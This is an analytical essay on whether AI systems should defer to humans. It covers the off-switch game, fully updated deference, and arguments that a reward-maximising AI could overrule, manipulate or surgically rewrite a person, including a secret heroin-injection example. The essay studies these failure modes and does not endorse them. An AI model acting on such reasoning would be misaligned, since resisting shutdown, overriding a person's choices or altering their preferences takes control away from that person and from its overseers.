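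A heating system that assumed comfort either rises or falls steadily with temperature would have this problem. If someone could choose between 16, 19 and 22 degrees, the system could never conclude that they want 19 most. The woman's home system has the same problem if the variety reading is right. Because it scores every evening separately, it has no reward function that ranks a mixture of evenings above repeating the best one every night, so it would overrule her when she was making no mistakes.

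Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it checks whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. A maximum likelihood robot with the right features almost always would. If the robot often would not, it probably lacks a feature, and it stays obedient from then on. In the simulations, a robot using this test did better than the ordinary one when features were missing, and equally well when none were. The test would not detect a bias like temptation, though, because a robot can easily explain nightly requests for another episode by concluding that the person wants one.

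"Should Robots Be Obedient?" concludes that robots should eventually decide when to follow orders. Until then, it says, designers must make sure that robots err on the side of obedience, because a robot with a wrong model of the person can do worse by disobeying than by obeying, a loss the paper calls "rebellion regret".

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the paper's authors, discussed this conclusion with Filan in a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP. Filan distinguished calculated deference, in which an AI weighs whether to obey, from deference without such weighing. Hadfield-Menell said that the calculated kind suits cases, perhaps including self-driving cars, where designers think they have identified the considerations that matter. In other cases, he would have the system simply defer for a long initial period. Filan also asked whether an AI could tell an irrational person from one who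 is acting on something the AI has missed. Hadfield-Menell answered that in at least some cases it could not, unless it had a normative assumption.

### The off-switch game

This model of supervision is an *assistance game*, in which a person and an AI both aim to maximise the person's reward but only the person knows what that reward is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a simpler example, about a robot's incentive to let a person stop it.

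The robot is unsure how much an action it is considering is worth to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. A rational person allows the action only when it is worth at least 0, so waiting lets the robot take good actions and avoid bad ones. Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

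In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example by Stuart Russell, another of the game's inventors. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It estimates that the hotel's value to her is between −40 and 60, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If it asks, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and in that case the hotel is worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 18.

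If the assistant thinks the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. It still does better to ask, but only just, and even a small risk of a wrong answer removes the difference. Neth supposes that Alice's answer is the opposite of what she really prefers with some fixed probability. She might be lying or deceiving herself, or the assistant might mishear her. He finds that the confident assistant should stop asking once this probability passes about 1.2%. The same calculation for other beliefs gives very different limits:

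| What the assistant thinks the hotel is worth | Value of booking without asking | Value of asking, if the answer is reliable | Highest error rate at which asking is still worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already derived a general condition of this kind. They assume that the robot's belief about the value of its action follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and they write π for the probability that the person allows the action. The robot's incentive to wait is then

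σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here E[π′] is the average rate at which π rises as the action becomes more valuable, so it measures how closely the person's decision tracks the action's value. P(correction) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot waits if the first term is larger than the second. For a Boltzmann-rational person, in the convention used here, E[π′] equals β times the average of π(1 − π), and it approaches 0 as β does.

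So the robot defers only if the person is not too irrational, and how much irrationality it tolerates depends on how uncertain it is. If it is certain, the variance is 0 and the first term disappears. It then loses by waiting if the person ever makes a mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that a robot should sometimes refuse to defer. They point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool has little uncertainty about what it should do, and that it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. But the formula doesn't distinguish adults from children. If a robot were confident enough about what was best for the woman's evenings, and rated her choices as poor enough, it would refuse to defer to her too.

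Designers could try to prevent this by making the robot less certain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

Later work has replaced the bell curve with beliefs that a machine-learning model derives from a person's actual choices. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) find that when the person has limited rationality, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the same researchers show that people can look irrational merely because they had to choose between options too different for them to rank. They may pick one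 today and the other next week. A robot that assumes people can rank all options will treat this inconsistency as error, which gives it a reason to stop deferring. The researchers propose letting people leave options unranked.

### Why uncertainty may not be enough

Neth concludes from the hotel example that uncertainty alone does not guarantee that an AI will defer to people. He grants that an assistant with good reason to doubt Alice's answer may be right to ignore it, provided its starting beliefs are sensible. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify people's values correctly, and now they must correctly specify the AI's starting beliefs about those values, which is presumably just as hard. He also gives a higher-stakes example from Russell, in which an AI has a plan to stop climate change that would turn the sky permanently orange. If the AI is confident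 enough that people will be glad of the plan, it goes ahead without asking.

Neth also argues that an AI might not value learning. The statistician I. J. Good (1967) proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, but his theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Designers might prefer an AI that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such an AI can have reason to avoid evidence that might mislead it. Exact updating also requires too much computation in general, so a realistic AI could not be sure of updating correctly.

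An AI that values information may still refuse to defer, because deferring commits it to acting on the answer. At an error rate of 2%, the confident assistant would be willing to hear Alice's opinion but would book the hotel whatever she said.

These arguments show that deference can fail, but not how often. Neth thinks misleading signals are common enough that no one should assume failures will be rare. But his 1.2% limit applies to an assistant that was already 90% sure Alice would like the hotel. The less confident assistant should keep asking even if nearly a third of her answers were wrong.

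### When the AI has nothing left to learn

An assistant's confidence will tend to grow as it gathers evidence. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, use those sources to learn what it needs, and then decide what to do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) counts the lack of other sources as a further condition on the result, alongside a sufficiently rational person and a robot that isn't overconfident.

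Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned this into a general criticism called the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it and includes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell. An uncertain AI defers because it expects to learn something from deferring. But it would do better, by its own standards, to avoid being switched off, learn everything it can about people, and then pursue whatever it has concluded they want. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being switched off now.

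The post illustrates this with an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. It asks people for their favourite colour, and once they have answered, it has nothing more to learn from them and so no reason to heed their protests.

Russell replied that this AI is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given the truth a probability of zero at the start. He also argued that an uncertain AI would still ask permission before doing anything that might cause harm, including continuing to observe people. And if its final estimate of what people want were slightly off, so that they received 99.9% of the possible reward, they would probably still be much better off than they would be on their own.

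Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He also expects any learning rule people currently know how to write down to end up far from what they value. According to Astral Codex Ten, the central question is whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell said that if designers had set up the inference correctly and the uncertainty was truly gone, nobody would need an off switch. He noted that people's preferences may drift, which would give the AI something new to learn. He also thought it was probably a mistake to design systems that end up as perfectly rational optimisers.

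The example of the woman's evenings suggests that Russell's condition is too weak. Suppose her home system gives a 60% probability to the slip reading and 40% to the temptation reading, so it has not ruled out the truth. Since both readings predict the same requests, further orders will never change these probabilities. The system calculates that a late night is worth, on average, 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 more than an early one. Over 100 evenings, it expects a gain of 14.6 if it obeys her and 20 if it keeps her up every night. It therefore overrules her because its starting assumptions slightly favored the slip reading, even though it is still very unsure what she wants. If the temptation reading were true, the system would be more than slightly wrong, because the two readings rank her evenings in opposite orders.

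Richer evidence, such as the laptop locked in the car, could still shift the probabilities. Benavoli and colleagues suggest a form of deference that does not depend on the AI's uncertainty. An instruction to shut down takes strict priority over the rest of the AI's task, so no expected benefit, however large, can outweigh it. Under this rule, the woman could always switch her home system off, however low it rated her judgement, but while it was running it could still ignore her when she asked for an early night.

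## The argument for changing the person

A home system could change the woman so that she stopped giving mistaken orders, instead of ignoring them every evening. In *Rationalising humans* (2017), Stuart Armstrong argued that an AI that maximises a person's reward function has a reason to make this kind of change to anyone who isn't perfectly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann give a version of the argument in an appendix to their paper and call it the darker side of the case that Milli and colleagues made for disobedience. On their account, a robot that best served an irrational person would take control away from that person.

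### Why any imperfection is enough

The AI in Armstrong's post makes a single decision. It can leave the person to follow their ordinary policy π, or it can perform surgery that makes them follow whatever policy the AI chooses.

Suppose the AI has settled on R as the person's reward function. If it leaves them alone, the reward it expects is V^π. If it operates, it can give them the policy that is best for R, which is worth V\*. So

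gain from changing the person = V\* − V^π

This is the person's regret, which is above zero whenever they do worse than the best policy would in a situation they might reach. An AI that can make the change without any downside will therefore make it, however small the regret is.

Armstrong's own formula has another term, because the AI may be unsure what the person would want after the operation. Let ε be a small probability that they would then want whatever the operation had made them pursue. If the AI makes them pursue a reward function R′, by giving them the policy π′ that is best for R′, it expects

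ε × V\*(R′) + (1 − ε) × V(R, π′)

where V(R, π′) is how well the new policy scores on the old reward function. If the AI chooses R′ = R, both parts contain V\*(R), ε drops out, and the gain is again the person's regret. An AI might do even better by picking an R′ that is easier to satisfy, which is the subject of the preceding post, *Pascal's mugging in reward learning*, but the argument doesn't need that possibility.

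For the woman who stays up late, full correction gains 0.269 units per evening on the slip reading and 0.731 on the temptation reading. The AI has to correct her only once, and the gain recurs every evening. Over 40 years, the total gain is about 3,900 units on the slip reading and 10,700 on the temptation reading.

The calculation is hard to dispute, so any objection has to concern its premises. There are five:

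1. The person has a reward function that is separate from what they do.
2. The AI has identified it well enough for the change to help.
3. The AI gives no weight to how the person comes to act as they do.
4. Changing the person is better than helping them or acting for them.
5. The AI maximises reward without *side constraints*, which are rules against doing certain things however much reward they would bring.

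### Whether there is a reward function to serve

The argument works only if what the woman wants differs from what she does. If she wants whatever she happens to do, she has no regret and the AI has nothing to gain.

*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* argues that people and other agents have values only if the observer makes strong assumptions about their rationality. It describes a simple agent that presses a button, B(0), every turn. If an outsider presses another button, X, the agent switches to pressing B(1), and pressing X again switches it back. Pressing X might have changed what the agent wants, damaged an agent that wants to press B(0), or cured one that had always wanted to press B(1). The agent's algorithm is compatible with all three descriptions, and an AI that operates on a person is in the same position as the outsider who presses X.

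*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a different doubt, based on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale exists for weighing them against each other. If Berlin was right, the paper argues, the "true utility function" that assistance games try to estimate does not exist. For the woman, an evening's fun and a clear head the next morning might be values of this kind, and then no fact would settle whether a late night is worth more to her than an early one.

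Incommensurable values would weaken the argument but not defeat it. Suppose that on some late nights she only scrolls through adverts, enjoys none of it and is tired the next day. Those nights are worse for both her enjoyment and her alertness, so an AI could identify them as mistakes without comparing the two. It could not make her perfectly rational, because that requires a correct answer for every trade-off she faces. The argument for full correction therefore assumes that a single score ranks everything a person might do, which is a much stronger claim than that people sometimes fail to do what they want.

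### When the AI is unsure which evenings are mistakes

Even if the woman has such a reward function, the AI can't determine it from her behaviour alone. It has to act on probabilities, and one might hope that its uncertainty would make it leave her alone.

Suppose it considers only the slip and temptation readings, and let q be the probability it gives to the temptation reading. An early night scores 0 on both. A late night scores 1 on the slip reading and −1 on the temptation reading. The expected values per evening are:

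- never staying up: 0
- always staying up: (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q
- leaving her alone: 0.731 × (1 − 2q)

| q | Never staying up | Always staying up | Leaving her alone | Gain from the better change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.37 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.73 | 0.73 |

Leaving her alone is never strictly the best option. Her policy is a mixture of the other two, 73% of one and 27% of the other, so its value is a weighted average of theirs. That average can't exceed the higher of the two values, and it equals the higher value only when the two are the same, which happens here at q = 0.5. At any other value of q, the AI does better by changing her. Its doubt reduces the gain and determines which way it pushes her, but is never a reason to prefer her actual habit.

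The value of q at which the AI switches to sending her to bed depends on details that her behaviour doesn't reveal. On the temptation reading, she would behave the same if a late night made tomorrow 5 units worse instead of 3 and she weighted that loss by a fifth instead of a third. A late night would then be worth 2 − 5 = −3 to her. Always staying up would be worth 1 − 4q, so the AI would switch at q = 0.25.

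The AI might have a temporary reason to leave her alone if it could find out more. Suppose q = 0.4. If it acts now, it keeps her up every night, for an expected value of 0.2 per evening. If it knew which reading was true, it could keep her up or send her to bed accordingly, for an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Leaving her alone for one evening while it investigates lowers the expected value by only about 0.05, so waiting is worthwhile if the investigation is likely to succeed. Once it has nothing more to learn, it changes her based on the probabilities it has reached.

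The variety reading breaks this result. Because it scores the whole run of evenings together, the value of the mixture is no longer an average of the values of the two extremes. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 50% to the slip reading, 30% to temptation and 20% to variety. Suppose also that on the variety reading, staying up every night would leave her 0.5 units worse off per evening than her present habit. Compared with leaving her alone, keeping her up every night is worth

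0.5 × 0.269 − 0.3 × 0.269 − 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.046

Sending her to bed every night is even worse, so leaving her alone is now the best of the three options. If the slip and temptation readings were equally likely, even a tiny probability for the variety reading would be enough to make leaving her alone the best option.

This protects her from full correction but not from smaller changes. If her loss on the variety reading grows with the square of the distance from her favourite mixture, a slight shift does her very little harm. The AI in this example would do best to move her from 73 late nights in 100 to about 80.

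### Acting on the wrong reward function

The change helps if the new policy scores better than the old one on what the person really wants, so the AI doesn't need to know the reward function exactly. Improving on the old policy is easy if the person chooses almost at random, but harder if they already choose fairly well.

Common models of human error may not be good enough even for ordinary assistance. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), AI assistants helped simulated people build structures. The researchers trained assistants with eight different models of a person and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants did worst when they were trained with models that treat people as rational or Boltzmann-rational.

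When an ordinary assistant makes a mistake, the person can still object, although *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a value learner with a faulty reward function may ignore the objection. If the assistant changes the person, she may no longer object at all. Suppose the temptation reading is true and the AI turns the woman into someone who always stays up. She will then behave exactly like someone who wanted late nights, and the 27 early nights that might have prompted someone to look again will have disappeared.

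Armstrong and Mindermann describe a mild version of this that could happen today. A machine-learning system shows people manipulative adverts, observes that they buy the products, and concludes that they really like what they bought. An AI that changes people and keeps learning from their behaviour could treat its own effect on them as confirmation that it was right.

### How the formal model leaves out the operation

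In the appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann attach a yes-or-no marker to every situation to record whether the AI has changed the person. The marker keeps the same value throughout and affects only which policy the person follows.

They then have to extend the person's reward function to these marked situations, which they do "by just forgetting about the boolean factor", so the marker doesn't affect the score. A morning on which the woman wakes up rested therefore scores the same whether she chose to go to bed or could no longer choose anything else. The model is built on the assumption that it doesn't matter how she came to act as she does.

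Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this in a footnote, where they say the main problem is that their formalism does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

If the reward function took the marker into account, the AI would have to subtract the harm to her of being changed. Suppose she regards the operation as a single harm of 1,000 units. On the slip reading, the gains from the correction make up for that harm after about 3,700 evenings, or ten years. On the temptation reading, they do so in less than four years. A fixed penalty, even a large one, therefore only protects people with too few years left for the gains to exceed it. The penalty would protect her however long she lived if she also minded the result, and each evening as a changed person harmed her more than the correction helped.

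### Whether a correct reward function would protect her

This suggests a reply to the whole argument. If people don't want an AI to change them, a correct reward function will include that preference, and an AI that maximises the function will leave them as they are.

In *Rationalising humans*, Armstrong grants that rewriting people would be fine if the reward function fully captured their preferences. But he notes that many people value their identity and their freedom from coercion, and he sees no easy way to express this as a reward. He ends by asking whether there is a way to encode "don't force me into becoming a mindless outsourcer".

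A reader replied in the comments that you would be safe with an AI that really understood this preference, because it would give a low score to any future in which it had coerced you. But the reader added that the AI searches for whatever scores highest on its model of your preferences, so it is in effect searching for loopholes in that model, and you are safe only if it finds none. For example, a reward function that penalised surgery might not penalise a home system that shifted the woman's habits by a minute a week.

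The reward function also has to specify whether the person's view before or after a change counts, because the change can alter their opinion of it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a man named Bob, whom an AI can expose to conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. Bob now scores the first exposure at −100, but once he believes, he scores each further exposure at +100.

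An AI that scores each moment by Bob's view at that moment will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead, because the later rewards outweigh the initial loss. An AI that scores everything by his original view will leave him alone, but it would also keep him a believer for good if he had started as one. Carroll and colleagues conclude that choosing between such rules is a normative decision. Similarly, the woman's dislike of being rewritten protects her only if the AI goes by what she thinks before the operation, since the operation could remove the dislike along with her late nights.

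### When the person refuses

Suppose the AI asks the woman whether it may correct her, and she says no. Her refusal is part of her policy, so it too has more than one possible explanation and isn't decisive evidence that she doesn't want to be corrected. She may value deciding for herself, or perhaps correction would make her better off by her own standards and she refuses because people fear unfamiliar things and give losses too much weight. Both explanations predict that she will say no and that she will struggle if the AI goes ahead.

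*Using the (p,R) model to detect over-writing human values* gives an extreme example. An observer could model people as wanting opiates above all else, and treat the lack of heroin injections as what overrides their rationality. On that model, refusing heroin is irrational, and an AI that injected people with it would restore their judgement.

An AI might dismiss a refusal without being sure that it is a mistake. Let r be the probability that the woman's refusal expresses a real preference, and suppose that, if it does, she would lose 1 unit every evening by being changed. If the refusal is only a bias, she loses nothing. Her expected loss is then r per evening. The AI goes ahead if r is less than the gain from the correction, which is 0.269 on the slip reading and 0.731 on the temptation reading.

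So the worse the AI thinks she is at getting what she wants, the more confident it has to be that she means her refusal. But her poor judgement, as the AI sees it, is also a reason to trust her refusal less, which lowers r.

Some refusals are mistakes. A frightened patient may refuse an injection and later be grateful that a friend persuaded them to have it. An AI that treated every refusal as final would sometimes fail people too.

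A planner can class resistance as a bias, but it doesn't follow that an AI would. An AI that has identified the woman's reward function must already have normative assumptions about what counts as an error, and those assumptions will usually have implications for refusals too. If it had learned them from human judgements, for example, it would presumably have learned that most people don't regard refusing brain surgery as a mistake.

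The dangerous case is an AI that has learned the woman's everyday preferences accurately but has missed her preference about being rewritten. An AI with a completely correct reward function accounts for how much she would mind and changes her only if the benefit to her is greater, while an AI with a badly wrong one doesn't do her any good. An AI could plausibly miss this preference because, although she chooses her bedtime every evening, nobody has ever offered to rewrite her, so her past behaviour may contain little evidence about how she would respond.

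### Helping the person instead

The AI in the appendix can only decide, at the start, whether to change the person or leave them alone. It has no way to help them, such as by reminding them of something or acting on their behalf, so the model builds in the premise that changing the person is better than helping them.

In the building experiment in *AssistanceZero*, simulated people with the best-performing assistants completed more of the structure while taking fewer actions themselves. The assistants achieved this without changing how those people made decisions, and the model leaves out that kind of change.

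The woman's home system is in a similar position. If the slip reading is right and she is always at home, ignoring her mistaken orders already recovers everything she loses, so an operation would add nothing. It would help only where the system can't reach. If she spends 10 evenings in 100 elsewhere, her remaining regret is about 2.7 units on the slip reading or 7.3 on the temptation reading. The AI should compare this remaining regret, rather than her full regret, with the downsides of changing her.

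Better assistance weakens the case for changing people, at least for tasks that somebody else can do. But nobody else can exercise for a person or keep up their friendships. If an AI counts failures to do these things as lost reward, helping may leave much of that loss in place.

Whether changing the person is worthwhile also depends on the price. A reader of *Pascal's mugging in reward learning* objected that brain surgery costs $50,000 to $150,000, much more than feeding a person, so an operation that stopped someone from needing food would cost more than it saved. The reader later accepted that the mathematics doesn't depend on this example and suggested replacing it with a trivial intervention that brings a very high reward, which would make the argument stronger. If an AI could change someone's habits with a few well-chosen messages, even a small regret would justify sending them.

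### Forbidding the change

Designers could prohibit the AI from changing people, no matter how much reward it expects from doing so. The argument would then fail even if all its other premises were true.

They would have to add this rule themselves, because standard methods don't include it. Carroll and colleagues say that most alignment techniques ultimately maximise a fixed reward function, and that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning maximise total engagement, such as clicks. These systems can increase that total by turning their users into people who click more.

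The rule is difficult to state precisely. Armstrong and Mindermann detect interference with a person by the regret it causes, but *Using the (p,R) model to detect over-writing human values* acknowledges that this measure has no natural default. An AI that leaves someone irrational also leaves them with regret, so their irrationality counts as the AI's failure. The post concludes that there is no clear way to distinguish "don't force people to act against their reward functions" from "make sure people maximise their reward functions". A rule based on regret could therefore require the change it was supposed to prohibit.

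The rule might instead list forbidden methods, such as surgery and drugs. This would be easier to check, but it would leave the AI free to use any method the designers had not thought of.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes techniques for changing an AI's motives. One aim is to let a reward depend on an event without giving the AI a reason to make that event more or less likely. Another is to make the AI behave as if a particular event could never happen. If that event were a successful change to how the woman makes decisions, the AI would see no point in operating on her. But it also wouldn't try to avoid causing that change by accident, since it would treat the change as impossible.

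Designers could also limit how far ahead the AI plans. With the one-off penalty of 1,000 units, an AI that planned only a year ahead would not operate on the woman on either reading. Carroll and colleagues consider this approach useful but imperfect, because planning less far ahead can create other incentives to influence people.

They also compared eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences can change. Some permitted influence that seemed undesirable, and the others were so cautious that in many settings the AI could do nothing. A strict rule against affecting how the woman decides would create the same difficulty for the home system, because even dimming the lights when she asks makes her sleepier, which affects whether she asks for another episode.

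## Correcting a mistake or replacing a preference

A rule that let an AI help people but forbade it to change them would need a test to distinguish helping from changing. Behaviour alone isn't enough, because shoppers buy the product whether an advert informs them about something they will like or persuades them to buy something they won't. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest using people's own reward function as the test. By that measure, people do better after an informative advert and worse after a manipulative one.

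### Override measured by regret

In their definition, an AI *overrides* a person's reward function when it puts the person in a situation where the person's actions lead to high regret. This doesn't require changing the planner or the reward function. A policy covers every situation, including being drugged or deceived, so the planner already includes what the person would do in those situations. The reward function then gives that behaviour a low score.

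The regret of an AI's action a is

Reg(a, R) = max V(b) − V(a), over every action b open to the AI

where V(a) is the total reward, as scored by R, that the person will collect if the AI does a.

This formula compares what the AI did with the best thing it could have done. It does not treat any action as neutral, including doing nothing, so leaving someone less than perfectly rational also counts as an override. If the woman's home system cannot affect her evenings, leaving her alone has a regret of 0. If the manufacturer then sends an update that lets the system correct her, leaving her alone has a regret of 0.27 per evening on the slip reading and 0.73 on the temptation reading, although nothing about her has changed.

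The definition refers to *high* regret, so a designer could set a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, tolerating her slips would not count as an override. But neither would any manipulation that left her regret below 0.3, and on the temptation reading, leaving her alone would still count as one.

Armstrong has suggested another test, which is to consider how a person would behave if they wanted something else. Someone who is merely incompetent would behave quite differently, though they would never pursue their goal very well. Someone whose preferences the AI has overridden would do the same thing whatever they wanted. The table applies this test to the woman, with a difference of 1 unit between a late and an early night.

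| Her condition | Late nights if she prefers late nights | Late nights if she prefers early nights |
|---|---|---|
| Her present judgement (β = 1) | 73% | 27% |
| Better judgement (β = 5) | 99% | 1% |
| An operation has fixed her behaviour | 100% | 100% |

If she does prefer late nights, the operation leaves her with no regret, so it passes the regret test. It fails the sensitivity test, but improving her judgement would pass. The sensitivity test is therefore much closer to what most people would mean by the difference between correcting someone and taking them over.

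Nobody can observe both columns, because the woman has only one of these preferences. Her behaviour under the other depends on which planner the observer ascribes to her. The test also doesn't help with an intervention that changes what she wants but leaves her judgement intact.

### The heroin example

In Armstrong's example of such an intervention, an AI can secretly inject someone with heroin. The person will choose more heroin if injected and an enormous feast otherwise. Armstrong considers two simple reward functions, generic pleasure and endorsed enjoyment, which is pleasure that people commonly judge to be genuine. He also considers a *twisted* reward function, which is generic pleasure after an injection and endorsed enjoyment otherwise.

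| Reward function | Heroin | Feast |
|---|---|---|
| Generic pleasure | 1 | 1/3 |
| Endorsed enjoyment | 0 | 1/2 |
| Twisted, after an injection | 1 | 1/3 |
| Twisted, without an injection | 0 | 1/2 |

There are also two planners. The rational planner always picks whatever scores highest. The hijacked planner does the same unless the AI has injected the person, in which case it picks heroin regardless of the reward function. Three of the six combinations reproduce what the person does:

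| Planner | Reward function | Choice after an injection | Choice without one | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Pleasure | Heroin | Heroin | No |
| Hijacked | Pleasure | Heroin | Heroin | No |
| Rational | Enjoyment | Feast | Feast | No |
| Hijacked | Enjoyment | Heroin | Feast | Yes |
| Rational | Twisted | Heroin | Feast | Yes |
| Hijacked | Twisted | Heroin | Feast | Yes |

Combining the hijacked planner with endorsed enjoyment gives the ordinary account, in which the drug makes people act against their own interests. Combining the rational planner with the twisted reward describes someone who wants different things in different circumstances and gets them. In the last combination, the hijacked planner with the twisted reward, the drug happens to force the person to do exactly what they would have chosen anyway.

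If the AI goes by endorsed enjoyment, injecting the person leads to heroin, worth 0, and leaving them alone leads to the feast, worth 1/2. The injection therefore has a regret of 1/2 and counts as an override. If the AI goes by the twisted reward, heroin is worth 1 and the feast is still worth 1/2, so injecting the person is the best action. By Armstrong and Mindermann's formula, not injecting them now has a regret of 1/2.

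This verdict depends on comparing a number from the pleasure scale with a number from the enjoyment scale, and the person's behaviour gives no evidence for that comparison. The AI injects the person in secret, so they never choose between heroin after an injection and a feast without one. Tripling all the enjoyment scores would not change any prediction about their behaviour, but it would make the feast worth 3/2, and an AI with the twisted reward would then leave the person alone.

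Learning more about people can make an AI's decisions worse. In another version of the example, the AI starts out more than 90% sure that heroin is bad for the person, so it doesn't force any on them. It then learns exactly how people behave. They mildly avoid heroin, but seek it desperately once someone has forced it on them. Because the AI wrongly assumes that people are rational, the only reward function that fits this behavior is a twisted one that scores forced heroin at 2 and no heroin at 1. The AI therefore forces heroin on the person, even though all its predictions were correct.

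Some readers objected that the example involves no irrationality, since it seems sensible to refuse heroin before you are addicted and seek it afterwards. One reader imagined a drug whose only effect is to cure its own withdrawal symptoms. You would have no reason to take the first dose but a good reason to take the second. On this view, heroin replaces the person with someone who has different preferences, and an AI that replaced people in this way might as well replace them with something even easier to satisfy, such as a rock.

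The reply was that "heroin replaced this person's preferences" and "this person always had preferences that depend on heroin" predict the same behaviour, so an observer needs another assumption to choose between these descriptions. Preferences that depend on what a person has been given aren't sinister in themselves. For example, someone given a single sock may go looking for another.

The objection seems right about the addict, who may be choosing well given how they now feel. But the danger remains, because the AI still has to decide whether the new person's satisfaction counts in favour of creating them. One reward function can describe the withdrawal drug, with withdrawal at −10 and both relief and never having started at 0. An AI using this function would gain nothing from giving the first dose. The AI has reason to give the heroin injection only if it assumes that a satisfied addict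 is better off than a satisfied person who never took heroin.

### Preferences that are easy to satisfy

With Armstrong's numbers, an AI that is unsure whether enjoyment or the twisted reward is correct injects the person only if it gives the twisted reward a probability above 50%. If heroin after an injection scored 100 instead of 1, the AI would inject the person at any probability above 0.5%. An AI may therefore act on a reward function that it considers very unlikely to be correct, if that function assigns a high enough reward to the outcome.

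Armstrong and Mindermann show that this can threaten even a perfectly rational person, who has no errors to correct. The AI can choose which new preferences to give them, so it looks for ones that are very easy to satisfy and hardly interfere with the old ones. Suppose such a person gets 1 unit of reward per evening. An AI could make her long for the porch light to be on, reducing her reward from everything else she cares about by 0.01 units. It assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to this longing counting as her real preference. If satisfying the longing would be worth more than about 11 units an evening, changing her increases the AI's expected reward. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is worthwhile even if God probably doesn't exist, because the possible reward is so large.

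Their own model caps the reward for any action at 1, which makes this much harder. But suppose the woman wants things that are hard to get and can collect at most 0.2 units per evening. With the lit porch scoring the maximum of 1, the AI would still change her if doing so set back her original aims by less than about 0.0008 units per evening.

*Optimisation in manipulating humans* considers an AI whose goal is to satisfy whatever preferences people agree to have. Such an AI will try to get people to agree to the preferences it can satisfy most easily, which depend on how the designers happened to scale the different reward functions. The scaling makes no difference if the AI can't influence people, so one could test for manipulation by changing the scales and checking whether people end up with different values. But according to the post, this test would miss manipulation if the AI turned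 people into yes-men who agree to anything it suggests, rather than fanatics for one particular goal, because that strategy would work under a wide variety of scales.

### Before the change, after it, or both

A natural safeguard is to judge a change by the preferences the person had before it. This works for the heroin injection, because heroin scores 0 on endorsed enjoyment and the feast scores 1/2. Judging by the preferences the person has afterward favors the injection, because their satisfaction is 1 if they are injected and 1/2 if they are not. The twisted reward assigns the same scores.

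Now suppose the person is already addicted and doesn't want to stop, and the AI could cure them without asking. (Many addicts do want to stop, and helping one who asks is a different case.) By their present preferences, heroin is worth 1 and the feast 1/3. By the preferences they would end up with, staying addicted is worth 1 and a cure 1/2. On either measure, the AI should leave them addicted.

| Preferences that set the standard | Inject a healthy person? | Cure an addict who doesn't want it? |
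|---|---|---|
| Those before the change | No | No |
| Those after the change | Yes | No |
| Both must approve | No | No |
| Endorsed enjoyment in every case | No | Yes |

The cure meets only the last standard, because somebody decided in advance that enjoyment is what matters. Rejecting the cure may be right if people are entitled to decide such things for themselves. But that isn't why it fails the standards in the first three rows, since it would also fail them if someone had addicted the person by force the day before.

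Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, including more refined versions of these:

| Standard | Preferences that count | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | Making people easier to please, if the AI plans far enough ahead |
| Final | Those the person has at the end | Almost any influence that the person ends up approving of |
| Initial | Those the person starts with | Preventing people from changing their minds |
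| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had at each moment without the AI | Some unwanted influence, but not helping people to develop better preferences than they would have had |
| Constrained real-time | Those at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how they develop | Often nothing |
| Myopic | Those that apply to the very next step | Influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
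| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | Whatever serves that set |
| Pareto-unambiguous desirability | All those the person could come to have | Only what every one of them rates at least as highly as inaction, which is often nothing else |

An AI that relies on a person's initial preferences can also change those preferences in the course of serving them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that follows his initial preferences will encourage him to become a poet and then to remain one, even though he now scores every day of that life at −10.

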